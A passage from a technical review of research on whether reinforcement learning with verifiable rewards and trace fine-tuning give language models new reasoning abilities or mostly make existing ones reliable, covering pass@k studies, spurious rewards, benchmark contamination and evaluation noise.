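The base 7B Qwen model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19, all of them among those 23.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. They tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection and on MATH-500. This comparison is cleaner because only the number of training steps changes.

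| Checkpoint | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the gaps at $k = 256$ were about a point, and the one on MATH-500 favoured RLVR. By 450 steps, the model had lost 5.2 points on Omni-MATH, a net loss of about 43 problems. So RLVR need not narrow a model's range much at first, but the loss grew with training as gains in pass@1 shrank. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms behaved much like GRPO. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but, surprisingly, greatly lowered pass@128.

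The trained model gives a narrower range of answers partly because it has become less random. When Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

They also make a stronger claim, that every line of reasoning the RLVR model uses is already present in the base model. They support it by showing that the base model assigns quite high probability to the RLVR model's solutions. But they tested this on only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model, so it is much weaker evidence than the coverage results.

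Trace fine-tuning did not show the same limit. DeepSeek-R1's 7B student, built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored above that base model at every $k$, as expected of a model trained on a stronger teacher's solutions.

### Right answers from wrong working

Pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes, which can raise the score substantially when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per question would find the right answer to about 64% of the questions.

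Yue and colleagues read the models' solutions to check whether correct answers were lucky guesses. They removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without working, which left 18. The base model solved 7 of the hardest of these at least once. Six of the 7 were clear enough to judge, and 5 of those had at least one sound solution, compared with 4 of 6 for the RLVR model. On the hardest GSM8K questions, the figures were 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the RLVR model. Luck evidently doesn't explain the base model's range on school maths, but six AIME problems are too few to say the same for competition maths.

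Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the models' reasoning on a much larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the answer and the reasoning are both correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR model made from it, at up to 1,024 attempts per question. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but stayed behind on the stricter measure at every $k$ on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, whose questions came out after the base model's training. The RLVR model's advantage was hard to see on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model found correctly reasoned solutions within a few attempts, and it had no advantage on Minerva.

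There were too many solutions to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judge each one several times. They also checked some of the hardest cases themselves. Their results held whether they required one favourable verdict, a majority or all of them, but repeated judging doesn't remove a consistent bias. A judge trained to reason at length might mark terse solutions as incomplete, which would lower the base model's score. The AIME result is good evidence that pass@k overstates base models' ability on hard problems with short answers, but weaker evidence that the trained model can solve problems the base model can't.

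Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO favours sound reasoning, assuming that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts are sound, and that sound attempts succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%. The average reward is then 0.26. A sound attempt has an average advantage of $0.9 - 0.26 = +0.64$ and an unsound one of $0.1 - 0.26 = -0.16$, before dividing by the standard deviation, so the update makes sound reasoning more common. The proof is convincing, but it doesn't show that RLVR teaches a model anything new, because the update can only reinforce sound attempts that the model has already made.

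In their 32B training run, the share of correct answers that had sound working rose from the first few steps, which is harder to explain as reweighting alone. Under the KL-penalised optimum for a single problem, that share would stay fixed, so the model was probably carrying something over from one problem to another. Progress was slow, though. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed working.

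### Training for longer

Researchers at Nvidia objected in 2025 that earlier RLVR runs might have been too short and too narrow to show what the method can do. They tested a longer approach, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with an extended GRPO run. To keep the model exploring, they used a KL penalty and periodically reset its reference model to a more recent checkpoint. They reported that the range of problems the model could solve had grown in tasks where the starting checkpoint did badly, including some letter-grid puzzles.

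Four researchers who worked on ProRL then helped to retest it in *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). The team sampled 4,096 or 8,192 answers per maths question, and at least 1,024 for most other tasks. For each question, they recorded whether the starting checkpoint and the trained model had each solved it at least once.

| RLVR model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
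|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Some of the gains and losses are due to chance. A question that a model solves on average once in 4,096 attempts will go unsolved in 37% of tests with that many attempts. Chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 48 gains against 175 losses, but it could explain 16 against 23. The two largest models kept about 99% of what they could solve before.

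The totals hide large differences between the puzzles. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of questions at the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting checkpoint. With 2,048 attempts both reached 100%, so all of that gain was in reliability. On a task about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% at the first attempt and the starting checkpoint 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the starting checkpoint 40%. On three other tasks, including a different graph-colouring one, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Those results support ProRL's claim, but they are exceptions.

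Researchers still disagree about how long to train. When Wu and colleagues followed another 1.5B model through 300 steps of RLVR, the number of OlympiadBench problems it lost rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at the end, while the number it gained fell from 13 to 5. On AIME 2025, it improved for a while and then lost those gains. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that these losses occur in an early phase, when the model exploits what already works, and that prolonged training then widens its range. ProRL was designed as such a prolonged run, but its model lost more than it gained on most tasks.

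Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with RLVR. At 256 attempts, the supervised version matched or beat the base model on all six maths tests, while the RLVR version did worse than the base model on four. On Minerva, RLVR scored higher than supervised fine-tuning with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%) but much lower with 256 (55.2% against 66.9%, with the base model at 63.2%). The supervised model learned from written solutions that the RLVR model did not have, so the two runs differed in the information they received as much as in the algorithm. The results still show that this base model could be trained to solve more problems, and that RLVR on the same dataset did not achieve this.

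### Problems beyond the starting model

Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting new ability. Nobody outside the lab that trained a base model knows what was in its pretraining data, and if the model already solves 96% of a test's problems within 256 attempts at each, there is little room for improvement.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025; ICML 2026), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided both problems by controlling all of the models' training data. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems, such as working out how many animals of some kind live in a zoo from relations between other counts. The number of operations sets the difficulty, and pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10. Because a program generated each problem, a program could also check every step of a solution.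 An attempt counted as correct only if all the steps and the answer were right.

They then trained copies of the model with GRPO, each on 200,000 samples of a different difficulty. On problems with up to 10 operations, RLVR raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever training problems they used, which matches Yue and colleagues' result. On harder problems, the outcome depended on the training set. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where pass@128 had started near zero. The largest gain was 42 points. Training on problems that were too easy or far too hard raised pass@128 much less.

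So both sides can be right about the tests they used. RLVR makes answers reliable on tasks that pretraining already covered, and it extends what a model can do when pretraining left room for improvement and the training problems are just beyond the model's current ability. This suggests training on problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, which is close to what Mistral did for Magistral.

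A second experiment tested whether skill carries over to a new setting. The pretraining data included problems of every length in one setting (a zoo, say) but only the simplest two-operation problems in another (a school). When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RLVR on both settings failed to teach the model to solve longer school problems. At 1%, it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. With a fixed amount of compute, using part of it for mid-training on problems at the edge of the model's range worked better than using it all for RLVR, by 10.8 points on the hardest problems.

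The models are tiny by current standards, can do only this kind of arithmetic, and had no instruction or preference tuning. The 1% figure may not hold elsewhere. The experiment is best read as proof that RLVR can extend a model's range, and as a plausible explanation of why it so often appears not to.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives another example, with a model of more practical size. It describes Manufactoria-HAS, a family of synthetic problems built to require strategies that a model would not have met before. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in several stages on 742 training problems from the same family, it solved all 100 test problems. This change is hard to describe as only an improvement in reliability.

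### Sixteen answers from each stage of Olmo 3

The studies above mostly compare a model before RLVR with the same model after it. Ai2 released Olmo 3 checkpoints from every stage, so researchers can see where the range of answers narrows. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers to each prompt from 13 of the 7B checkpoints on 15 tasks.

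On GSM8K, every checkpoint, including the base model, had a pass@16 between 94% and 97%. Single-attempt accuracy was 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Nearly the whole benefit of tuning on school maths is therefore reliability. Some of the base model's ability must come from the large amount of worked maths in its training, and results on a test this easy cannot show whether the same pattern holds on AIME.

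Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity by turning each answer into a vector representing its meaning and taking the average distance between answers to the same prompt. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Model | First fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
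| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (RLVR on the base model) | – | – | −7 | 93 |

In Think, trace fine-tuning caused almost all of the loss of diversity, and RLVR reversed a little of it. This fits poorly with the view that RLVR is what narrows a model's range. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early loss to the use of traces from only two teacher models. They also state that Instruct's fine-tuning started from Think's trace-tuned checkpoint and recovered some of the lost diversity.

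A model can lose diversity without losing ability, because much of what disappears is wrong answers. On the maths tasks, Karouzos and colleagues estimate that 57% to 64% of the drop in diversity remained when they compared only correct answers. They removed the reasoning traces before measuring, so a model that reached similar final write-ups by different routes would look uniform. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the loss of diversity did seem to reduce what the model could solve over repeated attempts. Think solved more problems than Instruct on a single attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer when given 16 attempts at each problem (pass@16, 95.7% against 98.2%).

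They also suppressed Think's traces by inserting an empty one. Its answers became no more varied, so their uniformity comes from the weights, not from reasoning first. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K, 28 on MATH's algebra problems and 32 on its geometry problems. For this model at least, much of the accuracy on harder maths depends on the written trace, whatever else training changed.

### How little has to change

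If a base model can already solve a problem, a small change should be enough to make it do so reliably. The smallest is to leave the model's weights as they are and take a majority vote over several of its answers. Voting over 16 answers raised the Olmo 3 base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points, about two-thirds of the gap between its single-answer accuracy and Olmo 3 Think's. It raised Think's accuracy by only 0.4 points, because Think's 16 answers were nearly always the same.

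In early 2025, s1 and LIMO found that about a thousand carefully chosen reasoning traces could produce a strong reasoning model. LIMO, short for "less is more", concluded that pretraining had already supplied the knowledge and the traces showed the model how to use it. That seems to explain much of the gain, but a thousand long traces contain millions of tokens of worked reasoning, so they could teach some methods too. Ai2 also found it worthwhile to use over two million examples for Olmo 3.

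Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. They froze an instruction-tuned model and changed each weight matrix $W$ only through

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^\top.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the strongest directions of $W$, the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices, and training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. Many layers can share the same $v_i$, so training can adjust as few as one number in total.

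Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K after GRPO training of only 13 parameters (26 bytes in total). The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives the model's score before this training as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. The results from training on harder maths problems are more useful.

| Trained parameters | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
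| None | 64.6 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

Training only thirteen numbers gave two-thirds of the average gain from training the whole model. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, which is too little to hold a collection of mathematical methods, so the update must be bringing out something the model already had. Morris and colleagues suggest that it may mostly change the model's style, for example by making answers longer. The thirteen-number result is the strongest evidence here that a large part of RLVR's effect is elicitation.

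These runs were short, though, and their final scores were modest, far below those of OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B after trace fine-tuning from the same kind of model. The remaining third of the gain needed more parameters. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five parameters. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and some Qwen models have improved even when the rewards were unrelated to correctness.

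With tiny updates, supervised fine-tuning improved the model much less than GRPO did. With 120 trained parameters, it reached 84% on GSM8K, while GRPO reached 95%. Morris and colleagues' explanation is that a demonstration trains a model on every detail of the text, relevant or not, while a reward trains it only on what separates right answers from wrong ones.

Studies of changes inside the network offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, traced which attention heads (the separate units of attention in each layer) were active when a model worked on maths problems. Supervised fine-tuning on traces brought many new heads into use, and most remained in use. Under GRPO, a few heads became active or inactive as the reward rose and fell, and the final set was small. Park and colleagues take this to mean that GRPO mainly helps the model make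 better use of mechanisms it already has.

Attempts to confirm that the new attention heads matter gave mixed results. Switching off some of them in the 1.5B model distilled from R1 lowered its scores on all four tests, by 1.5 to 10 points. Doing the same in the distilled 7B model raised three of the four scores, including AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 53.3%. A head can evidently become active without being needed, so the number of new heads does not measure the number of new abilities.

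### What would count as new ability

A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so its pass@k on any problem approaches 100% as $k$ grows. "The base model could already do it" is therefore always true given unlimited attempts, and the claim is useful only with a stated number of attempts. A model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 2%.

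The distinction is also less clear on long problems. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 38,000 attempts, so a test with 1,024 attempts will almost certainly count the problem as unsolvable. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model will solve the problem 37% of the time. It has learned no new step, but it can now solve a problem that it couldn't solve before with any realistic amount of sampling. This probably explains the gains that Zhang and colleagues found on problems with 15 to 20 operations, since the model had learned all of the operations in pretraining.

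Asking for three separate kinds of evidence is therefore more useful than asking for a yes or no. First, the trained model should succeed within a few attempts on fresh problems where the starting checkpoint fails in thousands, with the working checked. Second, simpler methods, such as a better prompt, a vote over many samples or a weight update of a few dozen bytes, should fail to produce the same change. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples in the prompt, so those models may have been able to solve more problems than the results showed. Third, and hardest to show, the trained model should use a method that the starting checkpoint does not use even on easier problems of the same type.

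RLVR on standard maths benchmarks has mostly failed the first of these. The Manufactoria result passes it about as clearly as a test of this size can, because the starting model failed all 12,800 attempts, which puts its average success rate below about 0.02%. The first is much easier to meet with trace fine-tuning, and R1's 7B student seems to do so, but its new ability comes from a teacher that already had it.

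## Whether the benchmark gains measure reasoning

A model's maths score can rise even if its reasoning hasn't improved. The model may recall answers from its pretraining data, or it may only have learned to put its answer in the place the grading program checks. A poor prompt may have made the starting score too low. And on an exam of 30 questions, a gain of several points can be luck. Researchers have found all four problems in published RLVR results, while the larger gains from trace fine-tuning have mostly held up.

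### Rewards that ignore the answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the correctness of the reward matters by replacing the verifier with progressively worse signals. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in maths, with GRPO and changed only the reward. One version rewarded any response with something in the answer box. Another rewarded only answers that matched a wrong label. To get these labels, they took the model's most common answer to each problem and kept only the problems where that answer was wrong. A third rewarded each response with a probability of one half, whatever its answer, so an answer of 96 to the clips problem was as likely to earn the reward as the correct answer, 72.

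| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Wrong label | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Anything in the answer box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

On MATH-500, where the model started at 49.4%, rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data of every model in the study, the correct reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

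The effect also depended on the model family. OLMo 2 7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and random or wrong rewards left the Llama models about the same or worse. So correctness does matter in RLVR generally. But a 20-point gain on MATH-500 by a Qwen2.5-Math model is not by itself evidence that the reward taught the model anything, and many RLVR papers of 2025 relied mainly on such models. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues state that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

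### Why a coin toss can help

Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already often wrote Python code in its answers before RLVR. It did so in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it had no way to run the code. Asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, predicted the output (10.816653826391969) without running it, and correctly concluded $3\sqrt{13}$. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with at most 35% for its other answers. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

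Shao and colleagues then produced the same habit without any training by making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they withheld the reward from any answer containing code, rewarding a filled answer box no longer helped, but rewarding correct answers still did. With rewards for correct answers, the model used code more at first, then less as it got better at solving problems in plain language. Rewarding correct answers therefore seems to do something that random rewards don't.

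Random rewards push the model in a particular direction even though GRPO's advantages average out to zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set amount, here 20%, GRPO ignores updates that would move it further in the same direction. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that starts with a probability of 0.85. Its probability cannot rise by 20%, because $1.2 \times 0.85 = 1.02$, so clipping can cancel only downward pushes on it. Tokens that the model already favours therefore tend to become more likely. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards gave no dependable improvement, though individual runs sometimes improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw the same bias in a toy problem with two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards whichever option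 was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, did not.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes instead that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because it produces fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether this explanation is sufficient. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 4.5 points when trained on one set of answers and 13.7 on the other, while the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 and 2.9. Both were trained on the same number of rewarded wrong answers, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

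Mao and colleagues used newly generated arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, so the models could not have memorised the answers. At the end of pretraining, random rewards added an average of 4.3 points and correct rewards added 79.5. At the first mid-training checkpoint, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points, mostly because four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect of random rewards was erratic, exceeding 10 points at only three of the twelve mid-training checkpoints. When the questions were replaced with random tokens but the prompt kept a maths instruction, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%.

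Recalled test answers therefore can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. Familiarity with the type of problem still could, because Ai2 put billions of tokens of rewritten GSM8K-style problems into OLMo 2's mid-training. A model trained on that many solutions may need only a little fine-tuning to write in the same way.

### Answers in the pretraining data

There is direct evidence that Qwen memorised questions from the older benchmarks. Wu and colleagues gave models the first part of a test question and checked whether they could finish it word for word. One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and asks when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question. The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a question, reproduced the rest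 exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right final answer to 53.6% of MATH-500 questions when shown only 60% of each question, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Its rate drops to zero on the tests released after the Qwen2.5 models, which is hard to explain except by contamination.

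Wu and colleagues then repeated the random-reward experiment on arithmetic expressions newly generated by a program. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts it made before this training. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and with inverted rewards performance collapsed. They conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains from random rewards on MATH-500.

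That conclusion is too strong. The new problems are unlike MATH questions, and because their answers are long decimals, Wu and colleagues used a different reward that gave partial credit for near misses. (If the answer is 8,586.0004, a response of 8,586.5 earns 0.75.) A habit that helps with a geometry question may be useless for evaluating a long fraction. Mao and colleagues did get gains from random rewards on generated problems, though with a different model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the supposed memorisation to particular layers, but it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards, so it would count any real learning as memorisation too.

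Later tuning doesn't remove what a model learned earlier. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B with 7,814 extra documents, one chosen at random from each matched pair. Seeing a document once raised the probability the model gave each of the document's tokens by about 2% on average, and 89% of that effect remained after instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR. For papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, which matters because popular benchmarks appear on many web pages. The study measured probabilities, not test scores, so it doesn't show how much an exposure raises a benchmark score.

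Developers try to filter test questions out of the training data, but the usual filters look for matching text. For Olmo 3's tuning data, Ettinger and colleagues removed examples that contained at least half of a test question's eight-token sequences. A copy of the clips problem with a new name, new numbers and slightly different wording would probably pass this filter. Training on such a copy makes the test a poorer measure of how the model handles unfamiliar problems, though whether it counts as cheating or ordinary practice is partly a matter of definition.

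### Starting scores that were too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the scores that seven widely read reinforcement learning papers reported for their models before training, comparing them with official or standardised scores for the same models. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested.

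*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, reports a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. From the higher starting score, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2. These smaller gains are rough, because they compare scores from two test setups, and a better setup might have raised the trained models' scores too. A fair test would use the same setup for the model before and after training.

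Wu and colleagues came closer to doing that. They found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher without the official chat template, the fixed text that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. A base model has never been trained on this template, so using it lowers the score. Much of the apparent gain from RLVR was the model catching up with the score it could already get without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes a meaningless, irrelevant prompt that raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as the coin toss did.

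This criticism applies most to RLVR on base models, which have not learned to answer in a set format. An instruction-tuned model has less to gain from format alone, although the choice of prompt still affects its score.

### How much of a gain is noise

On AIME, a single run is a very imprecise measurement. For a model that gets half of such questions right, the standard error on 30 questions is

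$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091,$$

or 9.1 points. A 95% interval is about 18 points either side. At a score of 80% the standard error is still 7.3 points.

Repeating the test removes only part of this error. If $p_i$ is the model's chance of solving question $i$, the squared standard error after $k$ runs is

$$\frac{1}{30}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{k}\right).$$

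Averaging more runs reduces the error from run-to-run variation, but not the error from the choice of questions. Ettinger and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.54 points on AIME 2024 for averages of 32 runs, which implies about 3.1 points for one run. If that is typical, the standard error of Olmo 3.1 Think's 80.6% falls from 7.2 points with one run to 6.5 with 32. Comparing two checkpoints on the same questions cancels only some of the remaining error, because a training stage may help with some questions and hurt with others. That is probably why RLVR lowered the 7B Think model's score on AIME 2024 and raised it on AIME 2025.

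The formula also casts doubt on a widely quoted figure from Hochlehnert and colleagues, who describe standard deviations of up to 15 points between random seeds. On 30 questions, chance alone can't produce a standard deviation much above 9.1 points. The 15 points are probably the gap between the best and worst runs. In their main results, the standard deviations on AIME range from 0 to 8.9 points.

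Those results come from retesting published models under one setup, with ten runs per AIME exam and the best settings for each model. Each cell below shows the score (%) before and after the extra training.

| Starting model | Trained model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Open-RS2 | RL | 28.7 → 31.3 | 22.3 → 22.7 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR | RL | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
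| R1-Distill 7B | Light-R1 | RL | 52.3 → 53.0 | 39.0 → 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | RL | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open Reasoner Zero | RL | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | OpenThinker | Traces | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. The 2.6-point gain on AIME 2024 is less than one standard error of the difference between the two averages. DeepScaleR's 8.3-point gain is about three standard errors, so sampling luck can't easily explain it.

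Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning tends to overfit to AIME 2024 while trace fine-tuning generalises. Oat-Zero fits this conclusion, since it gained 7.3 points on AIME 2024 and almost nothing on the newer exam, but DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero gained about equally on both exams. The table supports the weaker claim that many small RLVR runs in early 2025 achieved little.

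Olmo 3 offers a cleaner check, because Ettinger and colleagues tested all its checkpoints the same way and measured the noise on each test. To measure the noise, they ran 14 models three times each and averaged the standard deviations. Two single runs differ at the usual 95% level if their scores are at least about 2.8 standard deviations apart. The table applies that threshold to the 32B Think model. It includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because that test is the noisiest. The DPO column shows the gain over trace fine-tuning, and both RLVR columns show the gain over the DPO checkpoint.

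| Test | Standard deviation | Gain needed | DPO | RLVR, 750 steps | RLVR, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.25 | 0.7 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| AIME 2024 (32 runs) | 0.54 | 1.5 | +2.5 | +0.8 | +4.6 |
| OMEGA | 0.56 | 1.5 | +2.1 | +5.4 | +8.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 0.56 | 1.6 | +4.0 | +1.5 | +5.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.39 | 1.1 | +0.3 | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| GPQA | 1.48 | 4.1 | +1.9 | +0.5 | −0.9 |

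After 750 steps, the only RLVR gain above the threshold is on OMEGA, whose training problems were part of the RLVR data. The longer run also exceeds the threshold on AIME 2024 and ZebraLogic, by a wide margin. DPO exceeds it on the same three tests. These thresholds account for variation from rerunning a finished model, but not from retraining it with a different random seed, which could add more.

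### Altered problems and larger puzzles

A model that has learned a method should still be able to use it when someone changes the problem. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple rewrote GSM8K questions with new names and numbers, and in one version added a remark that didn't affect the answer. For the clips problem, such a remark might be that five of the clips were slightly smaller than the rest. Many models subtracted the irrelevant number. Accuracy fell by up to 65 points, but by only about 17 for OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) edited 279 of the hardest MATH problems. When the original method no longer worked on the edited problems, o1-mini's score dropped by 16 points, though some of that drop may be because the new problems were harder. Both studies suggest that early reasoning models relied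 partly on familiar patterns, but neither tested the same model before and after its reasoning fine-tuning.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, also at Apple, came closer to such a comparison. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, on puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of $n$ discs between three pegs, taking at least $2^n - 1$ moves. The ordinary models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better on medium ones, and both kinds failed completely on the largest. As the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, the reasoning models began writing shorter traces, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle hardly helped.

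Many readers took the collapse as proof that the models were not reasoning. Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the test had marked models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen also argued that listing every move for a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle exceeds the output limit, and that models could write a short program to produce the moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and found evidence for both sides. The model solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when a solution existed, but it still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, which takes only 255 moves.

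A small chance of error on each move would also make the completion rate fall sharply as discs are added. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes an eight-disc Tower of Hanoi 77% of the time, a ten-disc tower 36% of the time and a fifteen-disc tower practically never.

Later systems have gone well past these limits. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues completed a 20-disc tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by giving each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model with no reasoning mode, and taking votes. Success on a very long puzzle therefore needn't come from reasoning training. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic grids with two to six houses, Ettinger and colleagues measured 96.1% for Qwen3-VL 32B Thinking, which is too high for a model that collapses on the larger grids.

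### Problems newer than the model

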